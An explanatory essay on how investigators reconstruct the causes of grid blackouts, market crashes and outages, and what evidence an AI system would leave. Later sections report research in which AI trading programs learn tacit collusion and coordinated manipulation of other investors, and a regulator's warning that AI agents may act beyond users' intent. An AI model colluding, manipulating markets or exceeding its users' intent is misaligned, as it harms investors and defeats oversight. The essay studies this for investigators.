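Collecting the recordings took five months and about 150 formal requests, according to Lusa's *Experts emphasise lack of data, no blame attributed in blackout report* (2025). The panel could not reconstruct the sequence accurately until August.

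Investigators also have to put the recordings on the same clock. Control rooms typically collect readings every few seconds, which is too slow for a collapse like this one. Phasor measurement units (PMUs) get their time from satellites and record voltage and current many times a second, so investigators can match other recordings to them. Suppose a solar farm's recorder logs a sudden voltage jump at 12:33:18.9, and a PMU at the nearest substation logs what looks like the same jump at 12:33:16.5. The farm's clock is apparently 2.4 seconds fast, so the investigator subtracts 2.4 seconds from all its timestamps. A second event that appears in both recordings is a useful check, because the two jumps might have been different events.

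A clock that is half a second out can put events in the wrong order. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* (2025) gives the times of two disconnections at neighbouring substations in Badajoz as 12:33:16.460 and 12:33:16.820. Even with an accurate clock, a reading stamped with the moment of a disconnection may already include part of its effect, because a PMU calculates each value from a short run of samples. The panel gave this warning about the first Badajoz disconnection, when the recorded voltage was 435.4 kilovolts (kV). A voltage that high might explain the disconnection if it came first, but if the disconnection raised the voltage to that level, the disconnection must have had another cause.

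The table combines the panel's final figures with what it knew in October 2025 about why each piece of equipment disconnected.

| Time | Event | Known reason |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | 208 MW of smaller wind and solar plants lost; net demand on local networks up by about 317 MW | None |
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW lost in Granada | Overvoltage protection on a transformer |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW lost in Badajoz | None |
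| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | 928 MW lost in five provinces | Overvoltage protection for some, none for most |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | Loss of generation |
| 12:33:20 to 12:33:21 | Alternating-current lines to Morocco, then France, disconnect | Low frequency, then loss of synchronism |

According to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026), the panel's co-leader Klaus Kaschnitz put the point of no return at 12:33:18, which was 21 seconds after the disconnection in Granada. The last connection lost was a direct-current link to France, at 12:33:24.

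The panel could use the grid's frequency to check whether its list was complete. The individual records for 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 added up to about 930 MW, but the fall in frequency implied a loss of more than 1,100 MW, so some plants had probably disconnected without appearing in any record the panel had. The grid operator, Red Eléctrica, puts the loss at about 1,170 MW in its *Presentacion informe OS incidente 28 de abril*.

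### Removing one factor at a time

Once investigators have established the sequence of events, they build a computer model of the grid as it was just before the failure and adjust it until it reproduces the recorded voltages and frequency. They can then apply a but-for test by changing one thing and running the model again to see whether the failure still occurs.

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) reports that the panel used simulations to test whether more inertia would have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe. It found that more inertia would not have done so, but that larger margins of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The question had become political, and many people had blamed the blackout on solar and wind power because these plants lack the heavy spinning machinery whose inertia slows changes in frequency.

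Red Eléctrica ran its own simulation, in which generators obeyed the Spanish rules on voltage control and the grid stayed connected to France. The company had an interest in this result, which points to the generators' conduct as a cause. Even if the result is correct, the operator's conduct could also be a but-for cause. The Spanish government's *Informe no confidencial Comite de analisis 28A*, produced in June 2025 by a committee led by the energy minister, found weaknesses on both sides. Generators had absorbed less reactive power than the operator expected. But a plant the operator had scheduled to control voltage in the south-west had broken down the evening before, and the operator had not replaced it. After the voltage became unstable on the 28th, the operator called on another plant, which needed an hour and a half to start.

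The committee could compare the outage with earlier disturbances without relying on a model. On 22 April, high voltage had disconnected equipment on the same grid. That day, one power station absorbed more than three times as much reactive power as the most it absorbed during the critical minute on 28 April. The committee concluded that the station had been physically able to absorb more than it did on the 28th. As with the two Lion Air flights, the equipment was the same but the circumstances differed, so the comparison cannot explain why the station absorbed less.

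### The root cause tree

Investigators build a root cause tree by starting with the failure and working backwards. For each event, they ask what had to be true for it to happen, and they stop when they reach something people could have changed.

In the simplified tree in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the blackout follows from the cascade of disconnections, and the cascade from the fast rise in voltage. Several branches lead into that rise:

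- Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to run at up to 435 kV, very close to the level at which generators could disconnect.
- Wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output. When their output fell, they absorbed less, whatever the voltage was doing.
- Some conventional power stations did not control voltage as the rules required, and the rules did not say how quickly they had to respond.
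- Operators had to switch shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, by hand. At 12:32 only about 58% of their capacity was connected.
- Power lines were lightly loaded and so supplied reactive power.

The last two branches trace back to how the operators responded to oscillations, which are rhythmic swings in power and voltage. The grid went through two periods of them between 12:03 and 12:22. Operators calmed them by reducing exports to France and connecting more lines, but this raised the voltage. They had also disconnected some reactors when the swings made the voltage low, and did not have time to reconnect them. Bialek regards this overlooked interaction between oscillations and voltage stability as the direct cause. The panel listed many interacting factors and declined to pick one.

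A tree of this kind helps keep an inquiry from stopping at the last relay that operated. It is a weaker measure of how much each branch mattered, because engineers include a branch when they judge that it contributed, whether or not anyone has simulated the day's events without it.

### What nobody could establish

A protective relay or a separate recorder can save a fault recording, which shows the voltage and current just before and after a disconnection and often notes which protection operated. The panel investigating the collapse in Spain and Portugal never received recordings for many of the plants that disconnected beforehand. The owners of those plants all told the panel that they had none. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's admission that, without the recordings, it could not identify why those units had tripped.

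Other data existed, but the investigators did not receive it. According to ENTSO-E's *Data Collection for the investigation of the 28 April 2025 Iberian Blackout* (2025), the association asked the Spanish energy minister for help in May 2025 because distributors and generators were reluctant to share data, citing confidentiality. Ebre Digital reported that 33 generating companies eventually consented and eight did not. The grid operators in Portugal and France had delivered their data on time.

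The panel also could not determine the exact order of many events, because some clocks were not accurate enough and some disconnections happened on parts of the network that the grid operator could not observe. The panel estimated the size of those disconnections. For example, the 317 MW rise in net demand may have come from rooftop solar panels switching off, a real increase in consumption, or both. Data from two manufacturers of inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid, later showed rooftop systems disconnecting as the voltage rose, but nobody had recordings from most of the homes.

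The general account is still well supported despite these gaps. Many independent recordings show the rise in voltage, and overvoltage is a good explanation for plants disconnecting while it was happening. Claims about individual plants are harder to support. Without a plant's fault recording, investigators can't tell from outside whether its relay operated correctly or had the wrong setting, and the panel found many wrong settings. They also can't tell whether the plant shut down because its control software sent a command.

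### Excluding a cyberattack

Smartgridsinfo (2025) reported that Red Eléctrica ruled out a cyberattack within two days, while state agencies were still examining the logs. The operator could hardly have known so soon whether other companies' systems had been attacked.

For its slower investigation, the Spanish government committee formed a cybersecurity group with members from the military cyber command, the intelligence service's cryptology centre and other agencies, and sent out six rapid-reaction teams. At Red Eléctrica and at other companies' control centres, investigators inspected systems on site and read documents and logs. For the power plants under those control centres, they relied on documents and on data requested from the centres.

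The teams gave priority to the 15 minutes before 12:33, then worked back through the morning and the previous day, going as far back as seven days. They looked for unauthorised access, malicious code, unexplained changes, movement between office and control networks, and unauthorised digital commands. They collected about 133 gigabytes of data and checked more than 1,000 public internet addresses against databases of threats and vulnerabilities. They also compared their findings with the methods of known attacks on grids and watched online forums for claims of responsibility.

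They found no sign of an attack "in the entities analysed", and the committee kept that qualification in its conclusion. It also disclosed that some companies did not gather their logs in one place, that some had not separated their office and control networks well enough, and that all cooperation was voluntary. The search could have missed an intruder who prepared the attack more than a week earlier and left few traces afterwards. The inspection was least direct at the power plants, where the disconnections happened. Reversemode's *A new Cyber-Physical Angle in Spain’s Blackout* (2025) analysed leaked data from thousands of solar inverters and noted that the committee had left the inverters' possible link to the oscillations under investigation.

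Still, the case against an attacker is fairly strong because it does not depend on the logs alone. The electrical evidence explains the collapse without one, and ENTSO-E's separate inquiry found nothing that pointed to one. But these findings do not rule out AI. The teams were mostly looking for intruders, and a company's own AI controller sending a bad command from an authorized account would have passed most of their checks.

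### The silent alarms of 2003

On 14 August 2003 a blackout spread from Ohio across the north-eastern United States and Ontario, cutting power to about 50 million people. In its final report, published in April 2004, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force traced the collapse to northern Ohio, where three of the utility FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines had sagged into trees between 15:05 and 15:41. None was carrying more than its rated load. FirstEnergy's operators did little in response because they did not know that their alarm software had stopped working shortly after 14:14.

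The task force could establish the loss of alarms fairly easily. Lines had disconnected without triggering any, and neighbouring utilities had telephoned the control room about trouble that FirstEnergy's staff could not see on their screens. Finding the reason took about eight weeks, in a search that the journalist Kevin Poulsen described in *Tracking the Blackout Bug* (2004). Engineers at General Electric, which had made the software, went through about a million lines of code and tried to reproduce the failure in a laboratory. They succeeded only when they slowed parts of the program down while feeding it alarms. This allowed two processes to write to the same data at the same moment, which is called a race condition. The corrupted data sent the alarm program into an endless loop. The two writes had to occur within milliseconds of each other, and the software had run for more than three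 million hours at various utilities without anyone noticing the fault.

A computer worm was a plausible cause at first. The Blaster worm had begun to spread three days before the blackout, and in January another worm, Slammer, had disabled a safety display at a nuclear plant that FirstEnergy ran. The task force's security working group interviewed staff at the companies involved, drew up a timeline of computer failures to compare with the electrical timeline, and consulted intelligence and law enforcement agencies. It also considered claims of responsibility made in the name of al-Qaeda. The group found no evidence that an attacker or a worm had caused the blackout or contributed to it. Because much of its timeline rested on interviews, General Electric's laboratory result was valuable support. The engineers had reproduced the failure using only ordinary alarms and unlucky timing.

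Whether the alarm failure caused the blackout is harder to determine. The task force's simulations indicated that cutting off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron, before a fourth major line failed at 16:05, would have prevented the wider collapse. Working alarms would have given the operators a chance to do that, but investigators cannot use a grid model to establish that the operators would have taken it. The task force also criticised the operators' training and the company's planning. An investigator would face the same difficulty if an AI system gave operators bad advice or none.

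### What an AI system would leave in the records

An AI controller acts on a grid through the same equipment that people and fixed-rule programs use. Any of them could open a circuit breaker, which the recordings show as a sudden step in current, or tell a power station to produce less, which they show as a gradual fall in output.

Equipment records can narrow this down. When a relay disconnects a plant, its fault recording should show a measurement beyond the relay's setting and name the protection that operated. If the breaker opened without any protection operating, someone or something probably sent a command, and the control system's log may show when it was sent and from which account. The fault recordings missing in Spain would therefore matter a great deal in an AI case.

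A response within a tenth of a second rules out a human decision at that moment, but it doesn't show that an AI system acted, because relays are as fast as any AI system. The frequency of an oscillation doesn't identify its cause either. The panel traced the first Spanish oscillation, at 0.63 cycles a second, to unstable power converters in one area of southern Spain, but a learned controller that overcorrected could produce a similar swing. Investigators would have to examine the controller to tell the difference.

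Shortly after 12:32 on the day of the Spanish blackout, large wind and solar plants cut their output by about 500 MW, and the voltage rose because they absorbed less reactive power. Plants can make such cuts in response to changes in schedules and market prices. The recordings show the size and speed of the reduction, but a trader, a simple rule that stops production below a certain price, and a learned bidding model would all have produced the same curve. To tell which was responsible, an investigator would need the instructions each plant received and the records of the software or person that issued them.

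A forecasting tool leaves even less evidence, because it doesn't control any equipment on the grid. If a model had given the Spanish operator too low an estimate of how many power stations it needed to control voltage that day, the measurements would have looked exactly as they did. To determine the model's role, investigators would need the original forecast the operator received, because rerunning the model with later data could give a different answer. They would also need records such as messages, phone calls and earlier drafts of the schedule to tell whether the forecast changed the staff's decision.

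## Reconstructing a market crash

Market investigators usually have much better records than blackout investigators. An exchange records the time of each order and trade, often to the millisecond, and knows which account made it. Even so, experts gave conflicting explanations of the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, lost about 1,000 points in a few minutes and regained most of them within the next quarter-hour.

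The selling program at the centre of the official account was fixed-rule automation, not AI. Little is known about the other programs that traded that day because outside analysts cannot access their specifications, as Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) point out in *The Flash Crash*. The case is still useful for AI investigations because many automated systems reacted to one another within seconds, and investigators had to work out from the outside what each contributed.

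### How the regulators rebuilt the day

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees trading in shares, ran the inquiry jointly with the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, the two agencies' staff released preliminary findings on 18 May and a final report on 30 September.

Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) quotes the SEC as saying it analysed trades in more than 19 billion shares, along with the best prices on each exchange, for each millisecond of the day, for over 7,800 securities. The staff narrowed the search by asking which market had moved first. They suspected the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. One contract was then worth a little over $50,000.

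About 250 firms traded E-Minis between 2 and 3 p.m. New York time, and the regulators' staff concentrated on the ten largest holders on each side of the market. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reported that one firm stood out because it traded from 2:32 to 2:51 and only sold. The regulators did not name the firm, but the press soon identified it as Waddell & Reed, a mutual fund company in Kansas.

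Trading records show when a firm stopped offering to buy, but not why, so the staff interviewed market participants. Many said that their systems had paused automatically when prices moved past preset limits, and that people then had to judge whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would cancel the trades, and whether a catastrophe had happened that they had not heard about. The interviews are weaker evidence than the trading data, because a firm that abandoned the market in a crisis would want to describe the decision as prudent.

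### The official account

MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces much of the final report's summary. Worries about Greek debt had unsettled the market all day. By 2:30 p.m. the value of the orders waiting to buy E-Minis had dropped from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 the fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The program was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price or how quickly the sale finished.

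The program's rule was to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, so it sold faster when volume rose, even if no new buyers had appeared. Suppose the market trades 10,000 contracts in a minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 30,000 a minute, the program sells 2,700 in the following minute.

The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade in fractions of a second and seldom hold large positions for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. In the same few minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts in all, and the fund company's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. The E-Mini fell about 3% in four minutes.

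Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 the high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts, nearly half the market's volume, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The report compared this to a game of hot potato. The price fell another 1.7% in those 15 seconds, and the orders waiting to buy shrank to about $58 million. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the E-Mini trades, paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover.

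By then the fall had reached the stock market. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, had been buying cheap E-Minis and selling shares or SPY, a fund that holds the companies in the S&P 500. As prices dropped, many firms that normally stand ready to buy shares withdrew or offered to buy less. Some orders to sell at any price were then matched with stub quotes, placeholder offers at absurd prices that firms post only because exchange rules require them to quote a price. Shares in the consulting company Accenture briefly sold for one cent. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes before.

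In the terms used earlier, the selling program was the trigger and the shortage of buyers was a contributing factor. The amplifiers were the program's own volume rule, the high-frequency traders' selling and the withdrawal of other firms. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, summed up the report in *Crash Cart* (2010) by saying that "there was no one culprit".

The report's figures allow a rough but-for test of the selling program. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who were reducing their holdings sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while those who were adding to theirs bought about 50,000, leaving a gap of about 30,000. The program had sold about 35,000 by then, so without it there would have been no gap if everyone else had traded the same way. That assumption is doubtful, because some buyers probably bought because prices were low, and some sellers were probably reacting to the fall.

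The program's selling was not enough by itself to cause the fall, because the program sold faster during the recovery than during the fall. It sold its remaining 40,000 or so contracts in about six minutes, finishing at about 2:51, while the price was rising. The same company had earlier sold 75,000 contracts over more than five hours, using several methods that took account of price and time. That comparison suggests that the speed of the sale mattered, although the markets were under unusual stress on 6 May.

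### Whether high-frequency traders made it worse

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, is the most detailed study of who traded. The researchers had confidential records that identified the accounts on both sides of every E-Mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. None of the more than 15,000 accounts was labelled by type of business, so the researchers sorted them by how they traded. An account counted as an intermediary if it traded at least ten contracts on one of the three earlier days, finished those days with an average net position of no more than 5% of its volume, and stayed close to that position throughout the day. The researchers classed the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers.

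Together, the 16 high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. The researchers then measured, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with the price. During the crash, this relationship changed for the market makers, but for the high-frequency traders it was not significantly different from what it had been on the three calmer days.

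An earlier version of *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011) concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but that their responses to the selling made it worse. The two versions are compatible, because a trading strategy can be harmless on most days and speed up a fall on one afternoon without changing. An investigator who finds that an AI system behaved as it always had should therefore not conclude that it played no part.

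The study and the official report agree on most points, but they are not independent. The report's account of the E-Mini drew partly on the study's first draft, and the researchers had all worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors. Their data also included only completed trades and omitted orders that traders placed and then cancelled, which later became important.

### Whether the markets lost touch with each other

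Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash*, accept that the large seller mattered but propose a different amplifier, a breakdown in arbitrage. The E-Mini and SPY follow the same index, so their prices normally stay together. If the E-Mini becomes cheaper relative to SPY, arbitrageurs buy it and sell SPY, which in effect lets a seller in Chicago reach buyers in the New York stock market. When arbitrage stops, the seller can sell only to the buyers who remain in Chicago.

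The two researchers had order data at 25-millisecond intervals and private trading records from Waddell & Reed. They found that arbitrage had broken down about a minute before the five-second pause. They wrote in INSEAD Knowledge that the shares whose prices first diverged across exchanges were also the first to crash. They describe their evidence as suggestive.

Aldrich and his co-authors cite the pair's estimate that arbitrage broke down at 2:44:27. By then the E-Mini had been falling steeply for about three minutes, so the breakdown could have caused the final plunge but came too late to have started the fall.

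It is also unclear why arbitrage failed. Aldrich and colleagues found that until the pause, orders for SPY on the Nasdaq exchange kept responding to price changes in Chicago, with a delay of as little as 7 or 8 milliseconds. Traders were therefore receiving the information but not closing the price gap. Aldrich and colleagues conjecture that arbitrageurs had reached the limits on how much they were allowed to hold. After the pause, orders stopped responding to Chicago prices until about 2:55, which suggests that the pause was a less complete remedy than the official account implies.

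### Whether late prices scared traders away

Nanex, a company that sells market data, became the best-known critic of the official account, using its archive of quotes and trades from all the US share, options and futures exchanges. Financial Planning's *Data Firm Blames High-Frequency Traders for Flash Crash* describes the sequence Nanex proposed, in which a surge in quotes came before the sale of $125 million worth of E-Minis at 2:42 and, almost immediately afterwards, the sale of more than $100 million worth of exchange-traded funds. Nanex believed someone had coordinated the sales. It also suspected a deliberate attempt to overwhelm the exchanges' systems, according to *HFT quote bombardment blamed for flash crash in May*.

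Nanex was right that some prices were late. According to ai-CIO's article *NYSE Confirms Price Reporting Delays That Contributed to the Flash Crash*, the New York Stock Exchange confirmed delays in its price reports, which Nanex had measured at up to 24 seconds. The claim of a deliberate attack is much weaker. Public market data does not identify traders, so Nanex could not tell from it whether one firm was behind both sales, and a large burst of quotes does not prove intent.

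Nanex also argued that the large seller had only posted offers and waited for buyers, and had never sold directly to buyers whose bids were already in the market. If so, the seller's program would have sold much less aggressively than the official account suggests. Menkveld and Yueshen, who had the company's private records, found that half of its orders were market orders, which sell immediately at the best price available.

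Aldrich and colleagues found another delay. Some trades in SPY take place off the public exchanges, and the firms involved then had up to 90 seconds to report them. From 2:42:45, shortly after the steep fall began, some of these reports were arriving late with nothing to mark them as old. The price of SPY on the public feed therefore flickered between its current value and a higher, outdated one. The gap between high and low prices exceeded 50 cents in 878 quarter-second intervals that day, but in no more than one interval on any other day they sampled.

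It makes sense for a program to stop trading when it receives two prices at once, so late reports could have driven buyers away. But the rapid trading could equally have caused the delay, if firms were too busy to report on time. The timing of the recovery does not show which explanation is right. The market turned upwards about 15 seconds after E-Mini trading resumed, when the late reports also paused, and Aldrich and colleagues could not tell whether one pause had caused the other. To find out, they would have needed to know which data feeds the trading programs used and why the programs stopped trading. The regulators did not believe that delays in market data were the primary factor.

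### The case against Navinder Sarao

Nearly five years after the crash, American authorities added a new suspect. The CFTC filed a complaint against Navinder Singh Sarao, a futures trader in London, on 17 April 2015, and a court unsealed it four days later, according to CAIA's *Authorities Offer Revisionism About Flash Crash* (2015). The Department of Justice brought criminal charges, accusing Sarao of spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone can accept them.

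Sarao's program typically offered 600 E-Minis at each of four prices a few steps above the market, and moved the offers whenever the market moved so that they would not be filled. Other traders could see 2,400 contracts for sale and might expect the price to fall. The authorities claimed that this contributed materially to the crash. Sarao ran the program for more than two hours on 6 May and switched it off at about 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest part of the fall.

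The first inquiry could easily have missed this. Sarao's large offers were not meant to trade, so they would barely appear in a study of completed trades, and the official reports' summaries of the order book did not show the imbalance accurately. The exchange's message records contained the orders, but in 2010 the investigators were mainly asking who had sold.

Aldrich and colleagues tested the accusation with every order message from the exchange, which let them count the offers and bids at ten price levels. Before the crash, offers heavily outnumbered bids at the distances from the market price that Sarao used. To see whether such imbalances move prices, they compared the imbalance in each five-second period with the price change in the next, on 34 days between April 2010 and August 2011. An extra 2,400 contracts at Sarao's usual levels lowered the price by at most 0.0135 basis points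 (hundredths of a percent), whereas the E-Mini fell about 500 basis points in the crash. The effect was statistically significant only if the sample included 6 May, the day of the crash.

This is good evidence that spoofing of that size does little on an average day, but weaker evidence about a day when buyers were already scarce, because a fragile market may respond to it much more strongly. Aldrich and colleagues accept that if other firms' programs were looking for imbalances so far from the market price, nobody could now disprove that Sarao's orders had driven some buyers away. They add that even if the crash would not have happened without him, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it. Whether he could have foreseen the crash matters for his responsibility, but not for whether he was a cause.

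Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to time already served and a year of home detention. Because he pleaded guilty, no trial tested whether his spoofing had helped cause the crash.

### Why the same day produced different answers

The table sets out what each account treats as the trigger and the amplifier.

| Account | Main evidence | Trigger | Amplifier or contributing factor |
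|---|---|---|---|
| SEC and CFTC staff, 2010 | Trades, quotes, interviews | Large selling program | Scarce buyers, high-frequency selling, firms withdrawing |
| Kirilenko and colleagues | Every E-Mini trade, by account | Large selling program, following the official report | Intermediaries with little capacity to absorb it |
| Menkveld and Yueshen | Orders every 25 milliseconds, the seller's records | Large selling program | Breakdown of arbitrage |
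| Aldrich and colleagues | Every order message at ten price levels | Large selling program | Unsettled market, possibly late prices |
| Nanex | Public quotes and trades | Sudden sales at 2:42 and a surge of quotes | Delayed prices |
| Case against Sarao, 2015 | Sarao's orders, including cancelled ones | None named | Spoofed offers |

Much of the disagreement comes from people studying different data. Those who studied trades found a seller, those who studied cancelled orders found a spoofer, and those who compared price feeds found delays. All three existed, so the dispute is about how much each one mattered. The explanation also depends on the chosen starting time. If the crash began at 2:32, the selling program is the obvious trigger, but someone who starts at 2:42 will look for a trigger in the seconds before that.

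Investigators cannot simulate a market crash with one factor removed, as engineers did for the Spanish blackout, because nobody has equations for how thousands of traders, some of whom use secret programs, respond.

Aldrich and colleagues built a simple simulated market in which two high-frequency programs followed the same rule. If the price had dropped by at least two steps over two periods, they sold to everyone at the best bid, then posted new orders one step lower. A third participant represented all other traders and acted at random. None of 100 runs crashed when this participant had 80% of the turns, but 53 did when it had 50%. Adding selling pressure modelled on Waddell & Reed's program raised the number of crashes to 2 and 68, respectively.

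In this model, the large seller makes a crash more likely, but a crash can happen without it, and the mix of traders matters more. However, the researchers invented the trading rules and say other models could produce similar crashes. The simulation shows a possible mechanism, but it is little help in estimating how likely a crash would have been in the real market on 6 May without the seller.

### Knight Capital, where investigators could prove the cause

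On the morning of 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest brokers in American shares, sent millions of unintended orders to the market in about 45 minutes. It traded 397 million shares in 154 companies and lost more than $460 million. The SEC explained the cause in detail in its October 2013 order against the firm.

Knight had written new code for its order router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The new code reused a flag, a setting in each order, that had once activated Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold as many shares as the customer wanted, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted those shares without retesting the rest of the function.

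In late July 2012 a technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. When the market opened on 1 August, flagged orders that reached that server activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal to stop. It turned 212 customer orders into about four million trades.

Knight's staff then accidentally ran the equivalent of a controlled experiment, which gave investigators an unusually clear comparison. The staff believed the new code was at fault, so they removed it from the seven servers where it had worked. Those servers then ran the old code, as the eighth already did, and developed the same fault.

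Several other things made the case easy. All the orders came from Knight, and the exchanges had its identity on record. The deployment history showed which server had which code, and the code followed fixed rules, so an engineer could read and rerun it. Knight's losses followed from its own trades, without a chain of reactions by other companies. Attributing the share price changes to Knight takes slightly more inference, but in 37 of the stocks the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls.

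If an AI agent at one firm had gone wrong in the same way, investigators could still trace the orders to the firm, the server and the model running there, but they would not find a misplaced counting function.

### When the traders are learning systems

A crash that involves many learning systems would resemble 2010 more than Knight Capital, with the further difficulty that the firms themselves might be unable to explain their programs' strategies. (A fall caused by news about AI is a different matter. In January 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in a day after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, but investors' alarm is enough to explain that.)

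Learning systems might also discover harmful strategies that nobody intended. *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) presents research by Wharton professors Itay Goldstein and Winston Wei Dou on how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy because a price has risen and sell because it has fallen. Suppose a share is worth $100 and several AI traders know it. If they all buy early and raise the price to $103, positive-feedback investors may push it to $108, and the AI traders can then sell to them at a profit. The price then falls back to $100, perhaps very quickly.

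*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), an earlier study by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, shows how programs can coordinate without an agreement. In its simulated market, the speculators were programs that learned by trial and reward and could not communicate with each other. They learned to trade less aggressively than competitors normally would, which earned them larger profits.

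This happened in two ways. In some conditions, the programs learned to hold back and to punish any price movement that suggested a rival was trading too much. In others, each program got a few bad results from aggressive trades, wrongly estimated that such trades were never profitable, and stopped trying them. An investigator with access to the programs could tell the two apart by forcing one program to trade aggressively in a copy of the market. If the others retaliate, they have learned to punish aggressive trading. If their behavior doesn't change, they probably share a learning error.

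The study used simple algorithms that trained for a very long time in a stable market, while real trading programs are more varied and face changing conditions. An investigator would still need the learning traders' models and records to show that they had coordinated like this in a particular crash.

Programs can also behave alike without having learned to coordinate. Nautilus argues that this happened in 2010, when the firms trading with Waddell & Reed's program generally used similar algorithms and so pushed the market in the same direction. An investigator can confirm from account records that firms acted alike, but needs the code to establish that they used similar methods, because they may instead have reacted to the same information. In 2013, for example, a false report of explosions at the White House, sent from the Associated Press's hacked Twitter account, caused a flash crash.

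If the models survive, investigators can separate these explanations by replaying the day's data to each model on its own, first with the other models' trades included and then without them. A model that sells in both replays was responding to the original news or signal, while one that sells only when the others' trades are included was reacting to those trades and helped amplify the selling.

Investigators should also test groups of models as well as single ones. Suppose ten firms' models each sell 200 contracts on the same signal, and the market crashes if it has to absorb more than 1,000. Removing any one firm leaves 1,800, so no firm is a but-for cause, although the NESS test would count each of them. But if six of the firms had bought their model from the same supplier, removing that model leaves only 800 and there is no crash. The supplier's model is a but-for cause even though no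 single firm's use of it is. An investigator can find this out only by knowing which firms ran which model, and account records alone do not contain that information. (The Consolidated Audit Trail, which American regulators ordered after the flash crash, links orders to customers, and EU rules also require firms to identify the algorithm behind an order.)

Proving manipulation may be even harder. American law defines spoofing by the trader's intent to cancel, and prosecutors could show Sarao's intent partly because he had asked a programmer for a function that would cancel his orders if the market price came close to them. If a learning system learned the same tactic on its own, there would be no such request to use as evidence. In December 2025, FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, warned firms in its 2026 oversight report that AI agents might act beyond what their users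 intended, and that their many-step reasoning could make the results hard to trace.

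## Reconstructing a communications failure and testing early claims about AI

Investigators took months to name causes for the flash crash and the Spanish blackout. In November 2026, a member of the US cabinet took less than five days to blame AI for a series of outages. Microsoft's email service failed on Thursday 12 November, the FAA stopped departures across the country on Friday, and JPMorgan Chase customers had trouble making payments on Monday. That evening Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security Secretary, told Fox News "I believe that it's the SI", using the administration's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Mullin was passing on the theory of a contact in the technology industry, whom he would not name. The contact thought that programs that write code and repair themselves could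 overwhelm systems too slow to keep up.

Investigators have since learned a good deal about the aviation failure, which makes it the best case for testing the theory.

### The ground stop of 13 November

A ground stop is an order that keeps departing flights on the ground. At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, radar feeds and radio links became unreliable at 17 of the FAA's 22 en route centres, which direct high-altitude flights between airports. Planes already in the air landed safely, and departures resumed at 8:15 p.m. Delays and cancellations lasted three days and affected 1.5 million passengers, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026).

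Seventeen centres are unlikely to develop separate faults in one afternoon, so the network they share was the obvious place to look. The defence and technology contractor L3Harris owns and operates it. Hanson (2026) reports in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that the FAA found the network was receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Modern equipment could probably have handled that rate, which is only 200 to 250 a second, but parts of the network are decades old.

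The FAA's early findings pointed to a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, as the sources of the traffic. L3Harris had been installing a device in El Dorado that afternoon, as part of a long programme to replace copper lines with optical fibre. Once the company blocked both sites, the network became stable again.

Blocking the two sites was a repair that also served as a rough but-for test. The result indicates that traffic from at least one of them was keeping the network unstable. Because L3Harris blocked both, it doesn't show whether traffic from one site alone would have been enough to do that. It also doesn't explain why the devices were sending so much traffic. Engineers could have learned more by blocking one site and waiting, but they had good reason not to while the country's flights were grounded.

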